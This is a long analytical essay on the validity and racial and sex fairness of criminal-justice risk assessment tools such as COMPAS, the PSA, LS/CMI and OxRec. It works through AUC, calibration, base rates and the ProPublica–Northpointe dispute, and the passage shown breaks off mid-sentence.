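Defenders of the tools argue that critics hold them to the wrong standard. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) respond to the Pretrial Justice Institute by arguing that "the benchmark is not perfection" but an improvement on unaided judges, who often have only a few minutes for each case. They add that judges will keep estimating risk with or without a tool, because the law requires them to.

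This is a fair reply, but a validation study can't show that a tool meets the benchmark, because it doesn't test any judges. The studies that do test judges, such as those in New York and Dane County, have had mixed results.

Whether an AUC is high enough also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Suppose Multnomah County can give extra help to 100 people. If it chose them at random, about 17 would otherwise be arrested again. If it chose them from group 6, about 32 would. The tool nearly doubles the number of people whom the help could keep from a new arrest, and the other 68 lose little by getting a few unnecessary phone calls. If the county jailed the same 100 people from group 6, it would jail about 68 who would not have been arrested again. Multnomah's judges use the scores to set the level of monitoring after they decide to release someone, and a modest AUC is much easier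 to defend for that use.

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin are less convincing about violence. They write that pretrial tools predict new violent crime at levels "much better than chance", but the flag in Multnomah did not. The definition of violence may partly explain this. They say typically less than 1% to 3% of released people are arrested for a violent crime, but the figure in Multnomah was 6%. A local group of judges, lawyers, victims' advocates and others drew up the county's list of violent offences, which includes first-degree burglary and hazing. A flag designed around a narrower definition might do worse on such a list.

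### What an AUC leaves out

Singh (2013) points out in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* that an AUC can't detect poor calibration, because it measures only ranking. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees too high gives the wrong temperature every day, but it would still rank days correctly from coldest to hottest.

equivant's post on the 65% standard says that the makers of a validated tool have "carefully calibrated their instrument". Researchers seldom check this. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 validation studies of sentencing tools, covering 597,665 people, and only two reported calibration. Both concerned the Static-99, a tool for people convicted of sexual offences. The usual measure is the number of people whom the tool expected to reoffend divided by the number who did, so 1 is ideal. In one study the ratio was 1.90, which means that the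 tool predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were. In the other it was 1.30, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1. None of the studies of COMPAS or the LS/CMI in the review reported calibration.

The Multnomah study doesn't test calibration either. It addresses whether the PSA's groups "match real-world outcomes" by showing that the rates rise from group to group, without comparing them with any predicted rates.

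An AUC also combines results from every possible cutoff, including many that no court would choose. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) describes a risk tool as a score and a threshold above which people count as high risk. A defendant's treatment depends on that threshold, so the false positive rate there is more informative than an average over all thresholds. Most studies in Fazel and colleagues' review did not report that rate.

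*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an example of better reporting. The researchers tested a tool called OxRec on 1,770 people. Besides reporting an AUC of 0.71, they examined the tool's calibration and used cutoffs they had set in advance. Fazel helped develop OxRec, so the study is less useful as independent evidence of the tool's quality.

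Even on AUC alone, the evidence for sentencing tools is modest. Fazel and colleagues gave most weight to 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tool's developers, since small studies and developers' own studies tended to report higher figures. The AUCs in these 16 ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Only one tested COMPAS, and only one tested the LS/CMI. Fourteen had a high risk of bias, often because American researchers could see records from only one state, so a person who moved away and reoffended would count as not having reoffended. The reviewers acknowledge that their checklist for bias comes from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime.

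### The effect of the base rate

A court that has classed someone as high risk needs to know how often such people go on to have the event. This share is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

*The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss review of 102 studies, applied this formula to four well-known tools. Their median AUCs were all between 0.68 and 0.71, but a high-risk label does not mean the same thing on all of them. For the LSI-R, the predecessor of the LS/CMI, the review estimated a sensitivity of 64% and a false positive rate of 43%. For the Static-99R, a revised version of the Static-99, the figures were 46% and 14%.

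| Tool and outcome | Base rate | High-risk people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| LSI-R, any offence | 27% (Austria) | 36% |
| LSI-R, any offence | 53% (Netherlands) | 63% |
| Static-99R, sexual offence | 2% (Germany) | 6% |
| Static-99R, sexual offence | 13% (Australia, high-risk patients) | 33% |

So with the same tool and the same AUC, a high-risk label could be wrong about a third of the time in one country and nearly two thirds in another. At a base rate of 2%, about 94% of the people the Static-99R labels high risk would not be reconvicted of a sexual offence. Its low-risk label would be right 98.7% of the time, but labelling everyone low risk would be right 98% of the time.

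These estimates come from only 24 of the 102 studies, because the others didn't report enough data for the reviewers to calculate error rates. The studies also used different cutoffs. The arithmetic still applies to any tool, including those for bail.

Because reoffending rates differ between places and have fallen over time, Weber and colleagues advise experts to rely mainly on a person's percentile rank and to treat the percentages in a tool's manual with caution. This avoids quoting an outdated risk, but a rank alone can also mislead, since someone in the top tenth of a low-risk group may still be unlikely to reoffend. The reviewers cite research showing that mock jurors and professional judges tend to overestimate risk even when they have the actual rates, and a rank alone doesn't help them correct the mistake. Weber and colleagues therefore also want experts to explain the positive predictive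 value in court, which requires a recent base rate for similar people.

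## Whether a tool validated on one population works on another

A base rate for similar people helps only if the people are in fact similar, and vendors can be vague about this. On its undated product page, equivant calls COMPAS "a nationally validated assessment" without explaining the phrase. It could mean that researchers tested COMPAS on people from all over the United States, or only that agencies in several states have run their own tests. Neither would show a county in Oregon how well the scores predict what its own defendants will do. On the same page, equivant lists "Norming and Validation Studies" among its services, which agencies would have little use for if national validation were enough.

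The CSG Justice Center warns agencies not to assume that a tool will be as accurate locally as it was in large studies or in other places. An agency that adopts a tool uses the same questions and points, but the accuracy of the scores also depends on local police, laws, court records and staff training, which may differ from those in the places where researchers tested the tool.

### What changes between places and over time

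Some differences between jurisdictions affect the score itself. The PSA adds points for a past sentence of incarceration, so a shoplifter who got a month in jail in one county will score higher for new criminal arrest than one who paid a fine for the same conduct in another. If clerks in one county often fail to record missed court dates, its defendants will look more dependable than they are. Assessors' attitudes and training also affect the scores from tools that rely on interviews.

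Other differences affect the outcome the score is meant to predict. Police in one city may arrest people for conduct that would only get them a warning elsewhere, and a state that legalises a drug will have fewer arrests for possessing it, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

A tool can also become outdated in the county where it was validated. In a 2018 law review article, John Logan Koepke and David Robinson used the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts based on data from before bail reform. Suppose a county starts sending text reminders, and missed court dates fall by a quarter at every score. The scores still rank defendants correctly, but the old percentages are now a third too high. Reform can also make the old percentages too low. If judges begin to release people they used to jail, the released group may be riskier than the one in the old data.

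Even without any reform, scoring gradually drifts from the rules as assessors get further from their training and new staff replace them. The CSG Justice Center therefore recommends revalidating a tool at least every five years, and sooner after a major change in policy or population.

### Ranking carries over more easily than rates

Suppose two counties use the same tool with the same cutoff. In both, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 70%. The only difference is that 30% of people reoffend in County A and 10% in County B.

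| For every 1,000 people | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| High risk, and reoffend | 180 | 60 |
| High risk, and don't reoffend | 210 | 270 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 46% | 18% |
| Share of low-risk people who reoffend | 20% | 6% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The tool has the same AUC in both counties, yet people rated *low* risk in County A reoffend slightly more often than people rated *high* risk in County B. A judge who moved from one county to the other and kept the same idea of "high risk" would be badly misled.

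If the base rate is all that differs, the correction is simple. It uses *odds*, the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The odds for high-risk people in County A are 180 ÷ 210, or 0.857. The base-rate odds are 300 ÷ 700, or 0.429, in County A and 100 ÷ 900, or 0.111, in County B. Multiplying 0.857 by 0.111 ÷ 0.429 gives odds of 0.222 for high-risk people in County B, which is a probability of 18%. This is a basic form of *recalibration*, which changes the predicted rates but not the order of the scores.

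In practice, the sensitivity and specificity may change as well. If unemployment is associated with crime in one place but is common among everyone in another, a question about work will be worse at distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people in the second place. Adjusting for the base rate cannot correct this.

### A Canadian tool in Minnesota

In *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*, Hamilton, Ursino and Kim tested the tool on an unusually large set of 131,899 assessments from 2012 to 2022 and gathered the views of probation staff at 43 agencies. Different assessors agreed very well about the same person, but the scores predicted general and violent reoffending only weakly to moderately and consistently overpredicted risk. The researchers also found bias across demographic groups and large differences in how counties used the tool.

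The assessors agreed with one another, so careless scoring probably doesn't explain the poor predictions. Hamilton and colleagues partly blame the tool, which they think is not optimised for the people on probation in Minnesota. Overprediction leads officers to spend time on people who don't need close supervision, and it subjects those people to more rules they could break.

Earlier research in Minnesota was more encouraging. *LSI-R LS/CMI Conversion* used data from 2009 to 2012 and reported that its results supported the validity of the LS/CMI. The researchers converted people's scores on the older LSI-R into LS/CMI scores and found that the two gave similar reoffending rates. That is reassuring for an agency switching tools, but it is a weak test of whether the LS/CMI suits Minnesota, because the LS/CMI scores were derived from the LSI-R scores. Fewer than half of the people in the high-risk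 group (42%) reoffended within three years.

The weak predictions in Minnesota may reflect a wider pattern in the United States. In 2014 Mark Olver, Keira Stockdale and Stephen Wormith pooled about three decades of research on the Level of Service tools and found that they predicted reoffending better in Canada than in the United States. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Validation Study LS/CMI Assessment Tool* gives a correlation of 0.22 between scores and reoffending for American offenders, and calls the scales useful on that basis. If half the people reoffend and the scores follow bell curves, that correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63. Jimenez et al. (2018) found moderate validity among 19,344 people on probation in Nebraska, but the scores predicted reoffending differently for minorities.

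The gap between the countries may reflect how researchers measure reoffending. Canada has a national system of criminal records, while many American researchers can see only one state's records and so miss some reoffending. That would weaken the correlation even if the LS/CMI worked equally well in both countries. Authorship is another possible reason. A 2011 analysis led by Don Andrews, who helped develop the tool, found higher figures in studies by the developers, many of which were Canadian. Developers may be too generous to their own product, or they may train assessors better than an ordinary agency does. Either way, an agency choosing a tool should expect results closer to those of independent studies in its own country.

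### The PSA in McLean County

The PSA's developers wanted a tool that would be informative anywhere in the United States. Because they used data from many places and avoided interviews, there is better reason to expect the PSA to work in a new county than there is for most tools. Local studies mostly support that expectation.

Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, tested the PSA in a central Illinois county of about 170,000 people. They started with 7,796 cases from 2016 to 2020 and excluded those in which the defendant was never free before the case ended, leaving 6,345. Most of the statistical methods they applied to these data gave moderate or strong evidence that the scores were valid, some gave weak evidence, and none suggested that the scores were invalid. The results on race and gender were inconclusive. Greiner and colleagues add that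 studies elsewhere have generally found the PSA valid, usually in the sense that people with higher scores failed more often. More recent results from Multnomah County fit this pattern.

McLean's data lacked arrest records from the rest of Illinois, so a defendant arrested in the next county could have counted as having no new arrest. The researchers had asked the state police for those records, but the request was still waiting for approval when they finished.

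Greiner and colleagues also point out that a tool can look less accurate when judges use it well. If judges detain the riskiest people in the top group, only the safer members of that group remain in the data, and the gap in outcomes between high and low scorers shrinks. The tool may therefore rank people better than the study suggests.

All this evidence is about how well the PSA ranks defendants by risk. Higher scores mean higher risk everywhere, but the failure rate at each score varies by place. In McLean County, a one-point rise in the score for missed court dates did not always bring a similar rise in the failure rate. A county can reasonably adopt the PSA based on studies from elsewhere, as long as it doesn't also use the failure rates from those studies.

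### Swedish data and Dutch defendants

The Dutch use of OxRec is a detailed example of what can go wrong when a tool developed in one country is used in another. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some time between 2001 and 2009. It estimates the percentage risk of reoffending within one or two years. The three Dutch probation organisations have used it since 2018 to help advise courts and prosecutors, recently about 43,500 times a year. They use it for prisoners, but also for suspects and for convicted people who were never in prison.

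The developers tested the tool on 15,401 people in the Netherlands before it was adopted. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's report on a 2025 investigation. The predicted reoffending rates were also much too high. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, both of which raise the score, but reoffended less. The developers responded by lowering everyone's predictions in the same way until the average matched the actual Dutch rate.

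This corrected the average but left the Swedish weights in place. The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 factors also differed from the originals. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch probation staff also count volunteering and looking after one's children. The researchers who ran the validation thought such changes might be one reason for the weaker predictions.

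Two of the original factors were missing. The probation organisations left out migration background to avoid discrimination, and the Dutch data did not include severe mental illness. The software gives everyone 30.75% of the points for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. It treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so a person with psychosis gets a lower estimate than the developers intended. The inspectorate writes that the proper way to remove a factor is to recalculate all the weights, because each depends on the others. The Dutch organisations could have done this with the data they had collected since 2018.

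The inspectorate also found programming errors. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who had not been in prison, and it gave drug problems the wrong weight. The inspectorate estimated that, because of these errors and the missing factors, OxRec gave the wrong risk category for general reoffending about 21% of the time, more often too low than too high.

The inspectorate calculated that figure by running all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the software. Some of those combinations may describe hardly anyone, so the share of real people with a wrong category could be higher or lower. The figure also mostly measures bad implementation, because the inspectorate compared the faulty software with a correct version that used the same Swedish weights. The drop in AUC and the overprediction are better evidence of how much the tool's predictions worsened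 because it was moved to a new population. The Dutch probation organisations have since paused OxRec and hope to use it again once they have corrected it.

The other tools in the investigation had even less local validation. Dutch researchers had tested the Static-99R, but on data from 1995 to 2002 and without checking its calibration. The inspectorate found no Dutch validation of two related tools, the STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. OxRec's problems were discovered partly because someone had tested it locally.

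### Women

Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that scores them like men will tend to overestimate their risk. In OxRec, being a woman takes 1.364 off the score for violent reoffending, which in this type of model multiplies the estimated rate by *e*<sup>−1.364</sup>, or about 0.26. A Swedish woman leaving prison would therefore have about a quarter of the estimated violent reoffending rate of a man with the same answers, and a version of OxRec that ignored sex would greatly overstate her risk.

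Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp reported a similar problem in 2016 with a tool that American federal probation officers use. Its scores predicted arrests for both sexes but overestimated how often women would reoffend. An AUC for women alone, like the one from Multnomah County, can't show this overestimate, because it measures only how well the scores rank women by risk.

COMPAS has separate norms for men and women, but these could make the problem worse. If women's raw scores are lower on average, a woman with the same raw score as a man will rank higher among women than he does among men. She may be in decile 8 and he in decile 7, although she is less likely to reoffend. Separate norms are useful to an agency looking for the women who most need help, but a judge comparing a man and a woman needs the actual reoffending rates of men and women with those scores.

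Another approach is to build separate models for men and women. Minnesota's prison system has done this since 2013 with its own tool, the Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR), now in its third version. *The Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Minnesota Screening Tool* reports AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80 for men and 0.73 to 0.81 for women, depending on the type of reoffending. These are high for the field, but they come from the study that introduced the tool, and first results are often better than later ones. The company equivant also sells a tool designed for women that focuses on needs and strengths the company considers particular to them.

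### Indigenous prisoners and the *Ewert* case

In 2018, Canada's highest court considered whether risk-assessment tools suited a particular group. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent decades in prison, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. They included the PCL-R and the Static-99, but not the LS/CMI. According to York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018), a high-risk label can lead to segregation and reduce the chance of parole, while low-risk prisoners have better access to rehabilitation and early release.

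Ewert argued that developers had tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research had confirmed that they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The prison service had known of the concern for years. In 2005 it said it would review its tools, and courts relied on that review when they dismissed an earlier case of his in 2007. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada* reports that the research was never finished.

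Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this duty covers the tools' results, and that the service had breached it by continuing to rely on the tools without checking them. The two dissenting judges thought the duty applied to the facts in a prisoner's file and not to conclusions that a test draws from them. Under their reading, an agency could meet the duty by keeping an accurate record of someone's convictions, even if it then used that record in a formula that didn't work for that person.

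The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) states that the prison authorities must show that the tools work for Indigenous prisoners. The Court did not find that the tools overestimated these prisoners' risk, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), a news report from the day of the decision, concluded that the prison service would have to review the tools or stop using them. Requiring the authorities to show that the tools work is much more demanding than the standard implied by "nationally validated", under which a tool is assumed to work for a group until someone proves otherwise.

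Many American agencies also could not meet this standard, because the groups are too small. *Predictive Validity of the LSI-R*, a research brief on Native American and other women at a halfway house in North Dakota, covered 375 women in total. The CSG Justice Center suggests that 500 people are probably enough for a local validation. If 30% of them reoffend and the true AUC is 0.65, chance alone could easily move the result by 0.05 in either direction. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, or 50 people, the margin is about 0.17. The study could then report anything from 0.48, which is no better than guessing, to 0.82, which is excellent, so a finding of "no significant difference" for such a group is very weak evidence that the tool works equally well for them.

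Researchers can combine data from several places to get a larger sample, but this assumes that, for example, Native American defendants in North Dakota and Arizona are alike in the relevant ways. Small numbers were less of an excuse for the Canadian prison service, since more than a quarter of its prisoners were Indigenous.

### Repairing or replacing a tool

The first step is to validate the tool locally. The CSG Justice Center recommends two measures of predictive validity: whether reoffending rises with each risk level, and whether the AUC is at least 0.65. A tool that predicted twice as much reoffending as actually happened could pass both, so an agency also needs to compare the predicted rates with the actual ones, overall and for each large group.

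It should also check what reoffending rate each label corresponds to. CPOC's *Elevating Evidence* reports that in a 2025 validation of a local tool in Sonoma County, California, 72% of people labelled high-risk reoffended. The tool separates people well, but 27% of those labelled low-risk also reoffended. By comparison, the Static-99R's top category starts at a rate of about 20%, although that tool predicts a much rarer kind of offence.

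If a tool ranks people well but predicts the wrong reoffending rates, recalibrating it or setting new cutoffs may be enough. Both are inexpensive, and neither requires staff to learn a new tool. People sometimes confuse these fixes with renorming, which updates the group against which the tool ranks a person. If "high risk" means deciles 8 to 10 and the comparison group is the agency's own population, about 30% of people will be rated high risk regardless of how many reoffend. Renorming can help an agency allocate a fixed number of treatment places, but it doesn't make the predicted rates more accurate.

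Minnesota is trying new cutoffs first. A draft of the state's risk assessment policy had made the LS/CMI the main tool for people on community supervision, and the policy took effect on July 1, 2026. Three weeks later, the Community Supervision Advisory Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) recorded that Hamilton's study had found the tool weaker than expected and not viable in the long term. Agencies may adopt the recalibrated cutoffs now and must do so by July 1, 2027. Higher cutoffs should reduce the overprediction, but they can't improve how well the tool ranks people by risk, and using the same cutoffs for everyone won't remove differences between groups. Several counties asked to see their own data first, which is reasonable because counties use the tool differently.

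For the longer term, the state's working group recommends a new tool for Minnesota (Risk and Needs WG, 2026). An independent contractor would first ask agencies what they need, and the state would then decide whether to build the tool itself or hire a developer.

In 2016, Tennessee began with an existing tool, the STRONG-R, and no local data to adapt it. The developers created a first version using their existing data on people who resembled Tennessee's offenders, and the state introduced it in 2017. They rebuilt it once they had enough local results. Hamilton and Kigerl, in *Never going to let you down*, report that this effectively eliminated the loss of accuracy that usually occurs when a tool is used in a new place.

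This is promising, but the people who evaluated the tool had also helped to develop it. Hamilton led the Minnesota study too, and its advice to consider a locally developed tool favours the kind of work Hamilton does. The advice may still be right, and the overprediction in Minnesota would need correcting whoever found it. But someone other than the developers would need to test a new tool, on people whose records the developers hadn't used.

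## Whether the scores treat racial groups alike

Hamilton, Ursino and Kim found demographic bias in Minnesota's use of the LS/CMI, but most of the public argument about race has concerned COMPAS. In its post on bias, equivant calls it a myth that risk tools are inherently racist and writes that researchers "have thoroughly debunked these claims", but it doesn't name the researchers. Another undated page, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, cites the company's own technical report and an article in *Federal Probation*. The report and the article both reply to a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and reanalyse the data its reporters collected.

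### What ProPublica found

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a higher risk score (decile 8) than Prater (decile 3). Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The comparison proves little, because Borden was also 23 years younger than Prater and COMPAS depends heavily on age.

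The statistics are much better evidence. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept those from before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated a medium or high score (deciles 5 to 10) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, including these Black and white defendants:

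| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **Base rate** | **51%** | **39%** |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **Share of new arrests missed** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Medium or high scores that proved right** | **63%** | **59%** |

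ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. White defendants were much more likely to have a low score among people who were rearrested.

The reporters also wrote that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same sex, age, prior crimes and later reoffending. This result is weaker because the model sorted defendants into only three age groups. An 18-year-old and a 24-year-old counted as the same age, although COMPAS scores fall steeply over those years.

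Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at people without a new arrest. Among them, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age in years, sex, prior record and type of charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Differences in these factors therefore explain part of the gap in false positives, but not all of it.

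### The replies

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had used statistics that did not account for the two groups' different base rates. The company preferred the positive predictive value, which is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. It argued in its technical report that COMPAS meets *predictive parity*, meaning that this share is equal across groups. ProPublica's own table roughly supports this, with 63% of high-risk labels correct for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

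The article in *Federal Probation*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, came out in September 2016. The three researchers used a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is unbiased if the same score goes with the same average outcome in every group. They kept 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and found an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. The rearrest rates at each risk level were also similar:

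| COMPAS level | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Black defendants (middle column) were rearrested at slightly higher rates than white defendants with the same label. If COMPAS exaggerated Black defendants' chances of a new arrest, their rates should be lower, so this is good evidence against one kind of bias.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. They called this "a somewhat different pattern of results". The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, but the rate for Black defendants goes from about twice the rate for white defendants to almost three times.

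They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was scoring pretrial defendants with them, so the objection counts against the county's use of COMPAS at least as much as against ProPublica's test of it.

Flores and colleagues wrote that they were making no "blanket statements" about race and all risk-assessment tools, that they did not endorse using the tools at sentencing, and that they could not say whether the findings held in other places. equivant is justified in citing the article in support of COMPAS, but the sweeping claim on its website is about risk tools in general.

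Both sides also worked from flawed data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people without a new arrest if their records covered less than two years, but kept comparable people who had been arrested again. This raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

The mistake has little effect on the false positive rates, which ProPublica emphasized, but it inflates the positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe preferred. ProPublica reported that 61% of medium and high scores were correct. With the corrected base rate and the same error rates, the figure would be about 52%.

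### Why both sides can be right

ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same people wrongly labeled as higher risk, but against different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of people with no new arrest had a medium or high score, while Northpointe calculated what share of people with a medium or high score had a new arrest. Chouldechova showed how the base rate of new arrests connects the two results.

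Take a group of *N* people, and let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the *false negative rate*, which is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed. The number of correct high-risk labels is then (1 − FNR) × *pN*. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who had no new arrest gives:

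false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and only the base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| New arrests | 500 | 400 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 240 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 160 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 600 |
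| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **27%** |

In both groups, 60% of people labeled high-risk are arrested again. The share of new arrests that the tool misses is also equal across the groups. But among people who are not arrested again, those in Group A are about one and a half times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the other group. No adjustment can remove this gap while keeping the other two rates equal, unless the tool becomes perfect or the groups' rearrest rates become equal.

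In Broward County, the miss rates also differed. If white defendants had had the same PPV and miss rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 23%. Most of the gap between the 23% rate for white defendants and the 45% rate for Black defendants therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

When base rates are equal, a tool can meet both standards. A 2023 study of the PSA in Kentucky found that men and women missed court equally often. It also found equal error rates and no evidence of predictive bias by sex.

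A court could equalise the false positive rates in Broward while keeping the PPV at the white defendants' level, but Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ a little, for example by setting separate cutoffs for each group. With separate cutoffs, two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

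### Which measure matters

The false positive rate matters most when a high score leads to harsher treatment. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. With a range of 0 to 12 months and Broward's false positive rates, among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If a high score led only to extra help, the same difference in error rates would do much less harm.

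However, a group's false positive rate depends on who is in the group. Suppose the police in Broward had arrested another 1,000 white people for trivial offences, and all of them had scored low and not reoffended. The white false positive rate would fall from 23% to 14%, and the racial gap would be much wider, although COMPAS would have treated every Black defendant the same. The philosopher Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He criticises the common idea of a "fairness tradeoff" for assuming that both measures capture something important.

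Calibration, the standard that Flores and colleagues used, also has a serious weakness, because a tool can meet it and still discriminate. A tool could ignore people's records and give every resident of a district the district's average rearrest rate. Its predictions could be right on average for each racial group, but a resident with no record in a heavily policed, mostly Black district would get the same high score as a neighbour with ten convictions.

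The replies showed that ProPublica's error rates are not enough to prove that COMPAS is biased, but they did not eliminate the gap in those rates, which Flores and colleagues reproduced. "Thoroughly debunked" is therefore too strong even for COMPAS. Some later writers have also overstated what the critics found. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin list Chouldechova among researchers who showed that ProPublica's analysis was flawed, but she confirmed the gap, explained it, and showed how it could lead to longer sentences for Black defendants.

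### When the arrest records are biased

Both measures count a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova warns that this could make tests of fairness misleading, since police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national figures she cites.

Recorded reoffending rates can differ between racial groups because the police catch offenders of some races more often than others. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 300 of the offenders in one group and only 200 in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are 30% and 20%, even though the true rates are the same. A tool trained on those records would rate the first group as one and a half times as risky. Researchers who tested it against the same kind of records could find it perfectly calibrated.

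The evidence that this happens is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey data in which Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. They also cite a review of many studies, which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.

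Their case is less convincing for violent crime. It relies partly on a gap between arrest and conviction figures, but the arrest figures are from 2015 and the conviction figures are from 2006. In the 2006 data, 39% of people convicted of violent felonies were Black, about three times the Black share of the population. Convictions may also reflect bias, so this figure doesn't establish how much violent crime each group commits, but it doesn't support the view that the racial difference comes only from arrests.

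Biased records can also affect the score itself, because past arrests and convictions are inputs. Leaving race out does not prevent this. Questions about work and schooling can have a similar effect where Black people have had fewer opportunities. The average COMPAS score in Broward was 0.6 standard deviations higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 0.34 standard deviations for the tool that American federal probation officers use. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the people assessed were different, but they suggest that the size of the gap may depend on the tool as well as the population.

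equivant's answer, that COMPAS also considers a person's attitudes and circumstances, only helps if those inputs are less affected by race than a criminal record is. The company gives no evidence that they are.

A better reply is that judges rely on the same records. A judge who sees two earlier arrests can't tell any better than a formula can whether a white person would have been arrested for the same conduct, and the judge can also see the defendant's race. Flores and colleagues argue that tools could reduce racial bias from its present level, however biased the justice system is. The New York study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found a large racial gap in release rates among defendants of equal risk, which gives this argument some support.

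A judge can discount a marijuana conviction from a heavily policed neighbourhood, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. Which is fairer depends on the particular judges and formula, and on what the judges do with the scores, so biased data are not a good reason to prefer either in general.

### Evidence from other tools

DeMichele and colleagues examined the PSA in 2020 using 164,597 cases from across Kentucky. They found no significant difference between Black and white defendants in how the scores related to new crimes or new violent crimes. For missed court dates, the relationship differed by race, but they concluded that this did not lead to disparate impact. They used the same kind of regression as Flores and colleagues, which mainly tests whether a score means the same thing for each group. The study was much larger than the one in Broward, but it doesn't establish whether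 the false positive rates were equal.

The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, which represents the agencies that often use these tools, lists 17 validation studies of pretrial tools in *Pretrial Assessments* (2024). One did not examine race, 12 have a "No" in the column for racial bias or disparities, and four have at least a partial "Yes". Two of those four concern the same Minnesota tool. The other two concern the PSA in San Francisco and the failure-to-appear scale in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

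This is fairly reassuring, but it is a count of verdicts and not a meta-analysis, so a small local study weighs as much as the one from Kentucky. The verdicts also depend on where NAPSA drew the line:

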